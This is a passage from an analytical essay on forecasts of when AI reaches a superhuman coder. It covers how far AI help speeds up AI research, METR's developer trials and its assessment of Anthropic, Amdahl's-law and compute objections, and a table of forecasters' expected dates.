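| Part of the gap | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.2 to 2.0 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 8.4 months |
| Second quarter | 2.0 to 3.2 | 1.5 to 2.1 | 6.1 months |
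| Third quarter | 3.2 to 5.2 | 2.1 to 3.1 | 4.2 months |
| Last quarter | 5.2 to 8.5 | 3.1 to 4.8 | 2.8 months |

With AI help, the total is 21.5 months, half as long as without it. Lifland's 80% interval for the final speed ran from 2.5, which would give 31 months, to 40, which would give 14. With Jurkovic's gaps and his final speed of 5.5, AI help cuts the wait from 33 months to 19.

AI's help matters even more if other resources grow more slowly. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers would halve around 2028 or 2029. If AI mastered RE-Bench in mid-2026, the worked case with AI's help would reach a superhuman coder in spring 2028, before most of that slowdown. Without help, about a year's worth of progress would remain at the start of 2029, and at half the pace it would take until early 2031. With FutureSearch's gaps, the unassisted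 date would be around 2036.

Lifland also ran both of his forecasting methods without the multiplier and concluded that it was important in both. In May 2025 he revised how the model handles diminishing returns, so that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. That change alone made the gap method's median date eight months later. All his revisions together moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030.

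### Objections to the model

Critics focused on the accelerating version of the forecast, in which the time horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date even without AI help. With the forecast's own starting values, that date is in December 2028, however short the horizon is at the start. The date is the same for an AI that can initially do only nanosecond-long tasks as for one that can do 15-minute tasks.

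Lifland replied that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also consider this kind of acceleration less likely. In the revised model, he made the rate of acceleration uncertain, and he said he gave the gap method significantly more weight. The objection is therefore strongest against the method that extends METR's trend. It also matters here because built-in acceleration would bring the date forward even if researchers never used AI.

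Another objection comes from Amdahl's law, which also limits how much extra agents can speed up a project. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it instant, research can go at most twice as fast. AI would have to do 88% of the work instantly to make research 8.5 times as fast, and 82% to reach Jurkovic's 5.5.

One reply is that researchers can change how they work. If code takes almost no effort to produce, they can build and test three designs instead of spending a week deciding between them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its staff produced eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) reasoned that if half the job were something other than coding, and every useful line of code needed a fixed amount of that other work, staff could never have produced more than twice as much useful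 code. In all the standard economic models he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output.

Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A reader who replied to Kwa suggested that teams may test more product ideas and find good ones about as often as before. In that case, much of the extra code would add little.

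Computing power is another limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute (the computing power a company uses for experiments) stays fixed, labour has to increase 49-fold for progress to go 8.5 times as fast. A superhuman coder would provide far more than 49 times as much coding, but not 49 times as many good ideas.

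Lifland's median final speed therefore looks high, but this affects the arrival date less than one might expect, because research goes that fast only at the very end. If AI could never do more than double the speed of algorithmic progress, the worked case would take 33 months, which is a year longer than with Lifland's multiplier but nine months shorter than with no help from AI.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

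In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes how 16 developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

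Those models are long out of date, so the 19% is no guide to today's agents. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from asking staff how much AI helps them.

This kind of trial has also become harder to run. In an update on its follow-up study, METR (2026) described selection problems that made the developers and tasks in the study less typical. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some developers chose tasks that suited AI when they had agents. Others produced work of a different quality, for example with more tests or documentation. If an agent helps a developer write thorough tests in the time that a quick fix used to take, completion times will not show the improvement.

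### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR next looked for a speedup in a whole company's results. From August to October 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. thezvi quotes the finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

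METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

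The estimate also depends on what counts as normal progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured rate, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, where agents are strongest. But some growth rates inside Anthropic had risen further in recent months, so the year's average could understate the current speed.

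METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff said AI mostly assisted people and did not yet make the most important contributions alone.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Months earlier, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report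 for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

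METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In a companion review of that report, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

### Could spending explain it instead?

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a company also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

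Rough arithmetic with Greenblatt's formula gives a similar figure. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in progress on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%.

But Tadepalli's argument doesn't imply that Anthropic would have made the rest of the gain without AI help. If the company bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, it would probably have bought fewer without AI. Estimating its progress without AI therefore requires knowing what the company would have done differently, as well as the 44% that AI contributed directly.

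Part of the recent speedup could have happened even if researchers had never used AI, because AI companies' growing revenue pays for more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026.

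New training methods can also speed up progress for a while. Epoch AI linked an acceleration in progress to reasoning models, which fits METR's view that causes other than AI help mattered in late 2025. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic's progress was still fast a year later.

### What a twofold speedup would mean for the date

If AI help accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, it makes progress 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure and say it puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

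In the worked case above, the overall pace reaches 1.7 when AI has crossed about a third of the gap. The table shows how much time would remain from October 2026 if AI were at that point now. The top row uses METR's figure of 1.4 with other companies' models, and the bottom row uses METR's upper figure of 3. In both rows, 80% of the acceleration is again due to AI.

| Speedup from AI help | Share of the gap crossed | Time left if help keeps growing | Time left if all help stopped |
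|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15% | 16 months | 36 months |
| 1.7 | 35% | 10 months | 27 months |
| 2.4 | 59% | 5 months | 17 months |

These figures assume that AI's ability can be inferred from how much it speeds up research, which could be badly wrong. OpenAI's agents still fail most research tasks of even a few hours when they work alone, so ten months looks too short. AI may have become very useful as an assistant long before it can do the work alone, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. The last column is less sensitive to this problem because it depends only on how much of the gap remains, not on how fast AI's help will grow.

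The AI Futures Project had already begun to forecast in a similar way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say their favourite new method tracks how much AI speeds up software engineers. They take the speedup minus one, estimate how often it doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder. For example, growth from a threefold to a ninefold speedup would be two doublings, because the speedup minus one rises from two to eight. This avoids deciding what time horizon an automated coder needs, but it relies on speedup estimates, which METR has found hard to obtain.

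### When do forecasters expect it?

Forecasts have moved in both directions since AI 2027 appeared.

| Date of forecast | Who | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
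| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone than an automated coder, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group's forecasters, had given this milestone a 50% chance of being reached before 2029. The forecast has since changed, mainly because of METR's assessment, and the new one assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

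At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had been moving its dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes Kokotajlo saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable predictions at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. In April 2026, the group moved its dates earlier again, largely because time horizons were doubling faster than it had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

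AI's abilities were therefore behind the scenario in July, but by November its effect on research seemed to be ahead of the scenario. Both could be true if less capable AI helps researchers more than the scenario assumed. But METR's estimate may be too high, and the forecast could easily move back, since it moved so far because of one heavily redacted assessment.

Others expect later dates. FutureSearch's median was 2033 because it assumed longer gaps, especially for work without outside feedback, where it thought weak planning could become the main bottleneck. Dwarkesh Patel estimates 2032 for AI that learns office jobs as easily as people do, because he thinks models can't yet learn on the job.

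Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives "powerful AI", a much more demanding milestone than a superhuman coder, about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027 and a better than even chance of arriving within ten years. That forecast predates METR's assessment. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt says he would forecast much earlier dates if AI had really increased productivity that much, but he thinks it very unlikely that it did. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

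Much of the disagreement between forecasters therefore depends on the size of the speedup. By Greenblatt's formula, making labour four times as productive with no extra computing power would make software progress 2.1 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. If research compute had also grown, a much smaller gain in productivity would produce the same speedup. The redacted data might show which explanation is right, but it isn't public.

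### Is any step impossible without AI help?

A leading AI company could afford to have people make enough long training tasks, which is one step that might need AI. If each of 2,000 month-long tasks took one person a month to prepare, the work would take 320,000 hours, or 160 people working for a year. At $150 an hour, that would cost $48 million. People could also write the test suites, review the code and design the experiments, as they did before coding agents existed. Choosing research directions is still mostly a human job.

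Diminishing returns are a better reason to think that people might never finish alone. If each doubling of total research effort brings the same progress, a team of constant size slows down quickly. A team that has worked for five years would need 15 more years for the next two doublings, and another 20 for a third. Companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring more people and buying more computers. Without AI's help, they would have to keep doing so, and each further doubling would be harder to pay for. Diminishing returns could therefore delay a superhuman coder by decades if many doublings remain, but they don't make any particular step impossible.

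Nobody can now directly observe how fast developers would progress without AI's help. METR's baseline for Anthropic, from March 2024 to October 2025, includes people who used AI to write code, and even the 2024 pace in the gap model includes some help from AI. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. A company could withdraw AI from randomly chosen teams for a few months and compare their results with those of other teams. But the teams without AI would still be using software that agents wrote and building on ideas that other teams had tested with AI.
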